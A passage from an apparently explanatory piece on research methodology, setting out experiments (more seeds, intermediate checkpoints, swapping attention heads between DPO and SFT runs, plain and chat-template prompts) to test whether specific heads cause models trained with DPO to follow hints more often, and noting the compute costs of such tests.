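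2. Train at least four seeds per method. If the ranges of the two groups don't overlap, four runs each give $p \le 1/35$, while three each give only 1/10. Use several learning rates as well, so that the methods can be compared at an equal change in behaviour.
3. Save intermediate checkpoints and repeat the circuit search on each. If the model starts following hints more often at step 100 and the heads change only at step 500, the heads can't explain the initial rise.
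4. Exchange the heads between DPO and SFT runs in both directions. Exchanging random heads would show the effect of disturbing the model, and exchanging the same heads between two DPO runs would show how much the effect varies between reruns.
5. Test new prompts in both plain text and the chat template, because a base model can seem immune to hints only because it can't handle the template.

The claim would hold if the DPO heads made the SFT models follow hints more often, the SFT heads made the DPO models follow them less often, and both effects were larger than the control effects in both formats. The researchers would also have to choose the measurements and success criteria before seeing the results. Even then, other components could contribute to the same behaviour, since more than one circuit can often produce it.

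Such experiments are much easier with small models. Chen and colleagues used models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, *Navigating by Old Maps* used models with 7 and 8 billion, and Ruscio and Thompson's comparison of objectives used one with 410 million. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are far larger. Chen and colleagues estimate that rerunning the DPO stage of the 8B Tülu 3 model even two or three times would take more computing time than the roughly 35 GPU-hours they used for all the experiments in their study.
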